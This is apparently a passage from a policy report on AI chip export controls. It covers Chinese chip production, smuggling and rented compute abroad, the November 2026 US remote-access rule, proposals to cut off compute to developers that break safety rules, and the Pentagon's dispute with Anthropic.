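| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

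A third of the year's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Another half use ordinary memory, which moves data more slowly, so Huawei designed them for the part of running a model that needs the least data transfer. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained revenue at two distributors.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, is only beginning to make this memory in quantity.

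Huawei also used processor dies from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. WireScreen, a corporate data company, says Reuters has reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies alongside memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Counting every Ascend chip as Chinese production therefore exaggerates what China can make without coalition parts.

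Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to about 9 times because its chips improve faster. Huawei would then make roughly 1 million H100-equivalents a year, about a hundredth of Nvidia's output.

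Smuggling could raise that figure without closing the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### All sources compared with American capacity

The table combines the estimates for imports and home production. The rows cover different periods and overlap, so they should not be added together.

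| Source | Period | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Legal imports and home production | To end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | None published |
| H20s alone | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | None published |
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | Quarter to October 2026 | About 80,000 | 60,000–96,000 |
| Huawei production | 2026 | 880,000 | At most 6% of Nvidia's output |
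| Chips in the United States | To end of 2025 | About 15 million | 14–16 million |

The 1.2 million figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that the alleged smuggling equals about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. The H200 row assumes that Nvidia's licensed revenue came from chips costing $25,000 to $40,000 each, and it counts sales, not deliveries to the mainland.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts American chip sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a world stock of about 22 million. According to the smuggling study's customs data, 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Applying that share to the two totals gives an American stock of 14 to 16 million. This assumes that the share was similar at the end of 2025, since the customs data extend into 2026.

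The same data put China's share at about 10%, or 2.0 to 2.2 million. Adding smuggled chips to legal imports and home production gives 1.9 million, which is close, although most of these numbers come from the same research group. The explanatory notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* say its ownership estimates exclude smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) says these were added on 30 April 2026. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips to the newer figures would therefore count them twice. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

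The leakage rate depends on how much China would have bought without the controls, which nobody knows. If China would have held 20% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 4.4 million, legal imports and home production would leave it 3.2 million short. Smuggling would have replaced 21% of that shortfall by Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range of 9% to 50%. If China would have held 30% of the world's stock, the median falls to 12%. The total leakage rate is higher in each case, because Huawei makes some of its chips to replace Nvidia's.

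### The effect on Chinese AI models

Chinese models may not be far behind despite a sevenfold gap in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If American capacity grew at that rate, it would take ln(7)/ln(2.5), or about 2.1 years, to increase sevenfold, so China would have about as much computing power as the United States had two years earlier.

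Better training methods shorten the delay. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, and developers in both countries know the same methods. Hardware and methods together would then have the same effect as a 7.5-fold annual increase in computing power, so a sevenfold gap in computing power would mean a delay of just under a year.

On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, an even smaller gap than the calculation suggests. This may be because Chinese developers concentrate their chips on fewer models or learn from published American work. The controls cannot account for the whole gap, since American developers were already ahead in 2022.

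Reports from Chinese companies give more direct evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive has called chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Software was part of the problem as well as the number of chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

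DeepSeek has also found ways to use fewer chips. For example, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek processes many users' requests together and gives different stages of a reply to different machines. But SemiAnalysis also reported that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

Comparing the best Chinese and American models may miss much of the harm that chip restrictions do to Chinese AI companies, because a company can use its chips to train one strong model and have too few left to serve customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but lower prices in China could also explain it.

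### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls are creating an industry whose chips will replace American ones. A former congressman writing in Townhall voted for similar restrictions on satellites in 1998, and says foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He expects the same to happen with AI chips. Huawei's revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find and report faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it.

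McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 and attributes much of the gap to export controls. Huawei's revenue growth is consistent with this, because Nvidia is also growing, and from a far larger base.

The critics' argument also assumes that more demand lets Huawei make more chips. In 2026 Huawei's output is limited mainly by its supply of memory, so extra customers cannot raise it much in the short run. Revenue from those customers could still pay for research and larger factories in later years.

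Selling American chips to China might not stop it from replacing them with its own. Beijing banned purchases of the H20 after Washington had allowed them, then kept most H200s out of the mainland even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. The American ban of April 2025 may have strengthened Beijing's case for self-sufficiency. But now that Beijing limits imports, Washington cannot restore Nvidia's Chinese market just by issuing licences.

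China is finding substitutes fastest where the coalition's controls have gaps. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which would fit more transistors into a chip without EUV machines. Many of the tools for joining the layers are not under export control. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to adopt a similar one. Stacking also makes faults more damaging, because every layer has to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, only about 1% of stacks made from two untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work, before counting any damage from joining them.

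## Compute rented from data centres abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's best chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train the model there and download it. Until November 2026 this appeared to be legal even for a company that could not have bought the chips. The estimates of China's computing power given above exclude computing power rented this way.

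Renting is an unusual kind of backfilling because the data-centre owner, a dissenting supplier, serves the target with chips it bought openly from the coalition. To stop this, a government has to control how the owner uses the chips after the sale.

### How renting escaped the controls

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this includes their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips freely, and no rule clearly stopped it from renting them to a Chinese firm.

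Export law applies to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

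The 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not explain whether chips that serve a Chinese tenant are "for" that tenant. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but anyone who could legally serve Chinese customers from those countries had no need to take that risk.

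Renting could also be cheaper than smuggling. If an H100 rents for a hypothetical $2.50 an hour, a year of continuous use costs about $22,000. A smuggled H100, at 1.5 to 2 times the usual price, would cost $37,500 to $80,000 excluding electricity, or about 1.7 to 3.7 years' rent.

When Washington allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required the buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised remote access, according to the rule in the Federal Register. But it had only guidance and the disputed phrase from 2023 to cover data centres in Southeast Asia.

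### Megaspeed, Moonshot and the Malaysian leases

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of one of the largest smuggling allegations, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to the Associated Press (2026). Diverting chips to China, as the company is suspected of doing, would be a crime, but the allegation is unproven. The rentals appeared lawful at the time. Nvidia counted about 86,000 processors in Megaspeed's data centres, so the company could have been renting out at most that many when Nvidia checked. The share that Chinese tenants used is not public.

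Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at an American think tank, told Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. He said the White House made the statement in autumn 2026, but he did not say how many servers Moonshot used, when it trained the model or who owned the servers. If the allegation is true, Moonshot used chips a generation newer than the H200, the best chip that Washington had licensed for China.

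Fedasiuk also notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. This is weak evidence about rentals because the percentage reflects where Nvidia sends its invoices, and the company has said that it ships most of those goods elsewhere. Fedasiuk says it is hard to assess how much computing power Chinese developers rent in the region.

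### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict these rentals. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that the chips are for any data centre outside the United States that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

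The threshold uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The rule applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The table uses National Law Review's figures for Nvidia hardware.

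| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the usual prices, 758 H100s cost $19–30 million. A customer with 757, one below the threshold, could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this run, in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which has about the same processing speed as the H100. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power.

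An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. The threshold applies to "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources and balance work among themselves as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm also says that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so putting an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian server does not exempt the server from the rule.

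As written, the rule also covers access through resellers and other intermediaries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it extends to customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

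Even after delivery, a data centre needs its own licence if it starts providing restricted access above the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers who sell without a licence must warn their customers of this. Officials will decide applications case by case. The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The operator must use the computing power only for that purpose and file a notice with the bureau.

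A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports on the recipients, chips and quantities. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

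Under its official text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. The Associated Press reported that it applied immediately on 16 November, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* gave a delay of 90 days. The 90 days are a transition period for data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold, which have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

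According to National Law Review, the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, because a chip installed inside the country has never been exported. This leaves a large gap, since a Chinese company that loses its lease in Malaysia could still try to rent in the United States.

### Whether the Commerce Department has the authority

Congress had been considering a law for the same purpose. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that the existing controls on physical exports didn't cover it. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when the Commerce Department acted.

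WilmerHale reports that the department had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to Fedasiuk, the department had considered regulating computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its own lawyers had concluded that it couldn't. An opponent in court would presumably cite both the legal advice and the department's support for the bill.

The best defence of the rule is that it mostly regulates hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips for a forbidden use, and governments have long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. This defence works well for new shipments but is less convincing for chips already in a foreign data centre. When a Chinese tenant replaces a Thai one, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips do not move.

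The bureau now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to mean that, even before the new rule, a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company needed a licence, with 50% as the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Those statements are hard to reconcile with the bureau's old advice that renting was outside the regulations. Even if the bureau is right, the new rule adds Chinese tenants that use less than half of a large data centre.

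Nvidia seems to have taken the older control seriously. Tom's Hardware reports that in early November, before the new rule came out, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

A law would settle most of the argument about future rentals and would be harder to reverse than the present rule, which depends on officials who may not all want it. The bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Since the bureau reviews licences case by case, a later administration could approve most of them without changing the rule.

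### What a data-centre operator can observe

A data centre's operator knows who signed the contract, which bank account pays the bills and how many chips the customer uses for how many hours. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. If thousands of chips run at full load for weeks and exchange data constantly, the customer is probably training a model, whereas a service that answers users' questions is usually busier at some hours than at others.

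The operator generally cannot tell which model the customer is training, because customers run their own software and can encrypt their data. It also cannot see who will receive the finished model. Suppose a Malaysian operator leases 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which sublets 800 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.7 million, so the lease needs a licence. If the reseller sublets only 700, the combined TPP is 11.1 million and the lease doesn't need one. The operator bills the reseller for 48,000 chip-hours a day in both cases, and its meters may show no difference.

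The rule therefore relies on customers telling the truth about themselves and their customers. Fedasiuk expects compliance to be fairly cheap, since operators should already know whom they serve. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need. Both could be right, because checking five large tenants is much easier than tracing the owners behind a chain of resellers. Fedasiuk notes that Brazil has relatively weak rules on disclosing who runs a company, which would make tracing owners harder there.

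A developer could also rent just under the threshold from several unconnected operators. That would work for separate experiments or for serving users in different places. Training one large model this way would be slow because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Connecting the sites might also make them count as "linked data centers".

The threat behind the rule resembles the one the United States used against foreign banks trading with Russia. A data centre needs Nvidia's next generation of chips much as a bank needs dollar accounts, so a large operator has a lot to lose by hiding a Chinese tenant. A shell company that plans to rent out one batch of chips and then close has much less to lose. In India only a direct warning seemed to work, so the first penalties against a well-known operator may matter more than the wording of the rule.

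### Host countries and chips from other suppliers

American officials can question an American exporter at home, but they need the host country's cooperation to inspect a data centre in Thailand. If the host country objected, it could forbid data centre operators to reveal their customers. Under the presumption against silent data centres, suppliers would then have to stop shipping new chips there, but the chips already installed would keep running. If world computing capacity continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, a data centre that received no new chips would keep less than a third of its share of the total after one year.

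In the rule, the bureau also threatens host governments directly. It plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible responses, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Cooperation might help the five named countries, because officials deciding on their licences will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with the bureau.

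Malaysia was already moving towards closer supervision when the rule appeared. The week before, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help to reveal missing chips but wouldn't identify tenants. Singapore's fraud charges over diverted servers in 2025 show some willingness to police smuggling, but they don't show what its government thinks of rentals.

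The positions of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are less clear. All five countries have a commercial reason to object, since a local operator now needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same city can buy without one. American companies may lose that advantage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting their data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

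Fedasiuk argues that China is unlikely to retaliate, because China denies that its developers depend on foreign computing power and so cannot easily complain about losing access. But China may not be that consistent. In 2025 it used rare earths as leverage to get American controls on affiliated companies suspended, and it could use them again without admitting that any Chinese model was trained in Thailand.

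A provider that wants to avoid American chips has few alternatives. Of the five large AI chip designers, only Huawei is outside the United States. Renting out Huawei chips in Malaysia would add little to China's total computing power, because Huawei could have sold the same chips at home, where they are already scarce. A new designer in a third country would probably need TSMC to make its chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips. Rented computing power is therefore easier to control through chip supply than ordinary cloud services are, at least until someone outside the coalition can make good AI chips in large numbers.

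### Ending access and recalling a model

A provider can cut off a rental customer within minutes, whereas a smuggled chip can keep working in China for years. The coalition therefore has reason to prefer rentals to smuggling if it cannot stop both. Banning rentals could also backfire, because developers who lose their leases will pay smugglers more for chips that nobody can switch off.

If a provider ends a lease, the customer keeps whatever it has already made. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that a breakdown doesn't destroy their work. If the provider cuts off a 150-day run on day 100, the developer can take the latest copy and finish the last third on other chips. If the provider waits until the run is finished, the developer loses only the chance to train its next model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so closing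 the Thai servers now would not take it away from Moonshot or anyone else.

The 90-day transition period matters for the same reason. In 90 days, about 1,300 H100s can supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, and 5,000 can supply almost four times as many. A Chinese tenant that expects its provider to be refused a licence can use the remaining weeks for its most important training run and postpone other work.

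A company that rents chips to run a finished model needs computing power every day to answer its users. If it loses the lease, it has to find other chips immediately or turn customers away. The threat of a sudden cut-off is therefore strongest against companies like this and weakest against a developer that has just finished training.

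## Proposals to cut off a developer that breaks safety rules

Some AI safety researchers want governments to be able to cut off the computing power of any developer that breaks safety rules, whatever its nationality. The target would be a company, often in the same country as its suppliers. A coalition of suppliers should be easier to assemble than CoCom was, because American companies design most AI chips and own most of the data centres, and the US government can give orders to all of them. But some of those suppliers own stakes in the developers they would have to cut off.

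### Customer checks and refusals

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that compute providers be required, as banks already are, to establish who each customer is and who controls it. This know-your-customer check would apply to any customer whose project exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. They suggest starting at the number used to train GPT-4 and revising it regularly.

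A computing provider can estimate from its own bills how many operations a customer has run, without looking at the customer's data or code. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer would need about 7 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 operations, a limit that regulatory proposals often mention.

For customers above the threshold, the provider collects the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and owners, including anyone who owns at least 25%, and checks them against government registries. It also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The government can order the provider to refuse particular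 customers.

Egan and Heim designed the scheme largely to close gaps in export controls. They add that if the government made the leading developers' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could require customers to confirm that they were complying before giving them access. A developer that could not confirm this would get no computing power, but the provider would have little way to tell if a customer lied.

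*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules, if necessary by withdrawing access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, considers ways to build enforcement into the chips. For example, a large training run might start only if several parties, each holding a digital key, agreed to it. The paper warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

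*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would stop all training above a threshold. It combines limits built into chips, a registry of the chips, and legal controls on their production and sale. Some of the chips' limits could take the form of licences that must be renewed for the chips to keep working, so a regulator could also cut off a single developer that broke the rules by refusing to renew its licences. According to the paper, some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready.

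### What the law allows

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have barred particular foreign customers. The proposal did not cover American developers. The department had not finalised it when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty.

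California's SB 1047 came closer to a safety penalty. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. A data-centre operator renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to identify the customer and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, but the bill set no conditions for using that power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

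The duty would also have missed some large operators, because it applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed, and the bill did not specify which speed to count.

No law in force in late 2026 appears to let a regulator order suppliers to stop serving a developer because it broke an AI safety rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and punishes violations with fines. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model from the EU market, but these powers apply to the developer, not its suppliers.

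American export law lets officials forbid suppliers to sell to a named foreign company, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power extends this power to data centres abroad. But these restrictions are based on national security and foreign policy, and a chip delivered within the United States is not an export. A federal court could also order a developer to stop training, but only if some law made the training illegal. A provider that knowingly helped the developer disobey the order could be in contempt.

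### A developer that rents its chips

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips for four months, or 400,000 chip-months, and normally rents from five providers. After it breaks a safety rule, four of them refuse to serve it. The fifth has 60,000 chips free, 60% of what the developer needs. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the run takes 400,000 / 60,000 = 6.7 months, a delay of 2.7 months.

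The table shows how the total length of the run depends on what the fifth provider has free and when the others refuse.

| Chips still available | Refused at the start | Refused after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 6.7 months | 5.3 months |
| 30,000 | 13.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 10,000 | 40 months | 22 months |

At a hypothetical $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $730 million at any of these speeds because the number of chip-hours is the same. But the fifth provider no longer has competitors for this customer and could charge more. If it doubled its price, it would earn almost $1.5 billion. A delay of 2.7 months is useful if a regulator needs time to inspect the model or go to court. Without a further order, the cutoff only delays the run and makes it more expensive.

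The developer might also avoid the checks altogether. At 40% of rated speed on H100s, the whole run takes about 4.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer could rent 100,000 chips from each of the five providers in turn, for 24 days each, moving a saved copy of the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would supply about 8.3 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 operations per customer would never trigger a check. Using one provider at a time also avoids the slow long-distance connections needed to train one model in several places at once.

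Egan and Heim expect some customers to split their orders, as bank customers broke up large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They propose that providers share information to detect split orders.

### A developer that owns its chips

Google and Meta own data centres, so no cloud company can switch them off. If their suppliers refuse to sell to them, they lose only new chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, world computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. A developer that starts with a share *s* and gets nothing new therefore has a share of

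s / 3.3^t

after *t* years. A developer with 10% of the world's capacity would have 5.5% after six months, 3.0% after a year and 0.9% after two years. Its share would halve about every seven months.

Refusing to supply a developer with new chips would be a severe commercial penalty if it was competing to serve more users, but it would not stop the next training run, because the developer would keep its existing chips. Better training methods would also let it do more with those chips. If these methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier for China, the same chips could in 2.1 years train a model that would take ten times as many chips today. Refusing new chips is therefore a weak way to stop a developer from building one particular dangerous model.

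Google would be especially hard to cut off because it designs its own AI chips. The US government would have to stop TSMC from making them or restrict the supply of memory for them, so even a penalty against an American company might require foreign cooperation or use of the foreign direct product rule.

### Amodei's alternative

In three essays in 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed controls on the models themselves and did not propose cutting off a developer's chips. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares AI regulation to aviation safety. Under its proposal, independent testers would examine powerful models for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and automated research that could increase those risks. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. The essay calls for democracies to deny chips to adversaries,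 but it does not propose restricting a developer's chip supply as a penalty. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's accompanying framework relies on civil penalties for false statements and the power to block risky models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, limiting the rate of progress by agreement among democracies, and then extending the limits worldwide. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that the second step could include computing budgets, which would cap how much computing power a developer uses. The three steps don't make suppliers responsible for enforcing these budgets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary agreements because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

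Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Neither article mentions cutting off a developer's supply of chips or computing power as a penalty. The three chip bills that Amodei supports in the essay, including the MATCH Act, aim to restrain China.

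In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi broadly supports the testing rules but asks what would give them "teeth". The question matters most for training, because a company can keep a forbidden training run secret but can't hide the release of a forbidden model. Evaluators inside the company might notice the run, and a cloud provider could stop it. A supply cut-off would therefore be compatible with Amodei's plan, at least for developers that rent computing power.

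### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, not over a breach of safety rules. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

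On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power, because Amazon and Google supply it and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The formal orders in March were much narrower. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. The orders left Anthropic's own suppliers free to serve it.

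Microsoft, Google and Amazon said within days that they would keep offering Claude to customers for work outside defence. Smaller contractors faced more uncertainty. They were asked, in varying terms, to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it was unclear whether the ban covered products such as accounting software that used Claude. National Law Review said some contractors might drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

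Two courts reached different results because the department had used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation. The law behind it required an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that enforcing a contract in good faith did not make a company an adversary. She also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

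On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

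The government had to win only one of the cases to keep contractors at risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

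The designation did not cripple Anthropic. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban, and Hot Air put it at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Most of its customers were outside the ban and could keep buying. An order to its cloud providers could have done far more damage by leaving Anthropic unable to serve those customers.

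The appeals ruling might complicate a safety cut-off. National Law Review warns that, on the court's reasoning, the government could designate a software provider merely because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The same reasoning might apply to a cloud company with the shutdown ability that SB 1047 required.

### Objections and replies

Some suppliers would lose money by obeying a cut-off order because they own stakes in the target. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. If a cut-off reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by a tenth, a supplier that owned 10% of it would lose $15 billion, in addition to the lost rent. A voluntary scheme would be unreliable. A legal order takes the decision away from the supplier, but only if the penalty for ignoring it is large enough. Egan and Heim report that American banks largely ignored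 their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A fine of that size would be too small to deter a supplier that stood to lose $15 billion.

Competition law is another obstacle to voluntary refusals. If cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse a developer, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, especially since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. The current legal debate is mostly about agreements between developers to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law only partly protects these. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this a ruse. Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate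 suggests.

A government order avoids most of this problem, because each supplier can obey it without consulting the others. Sharing customer records to catch split orders is harder to defend, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what the law permits. Providers could instead send their records to the regulator, which could match them without showing any company its rivals' customers.

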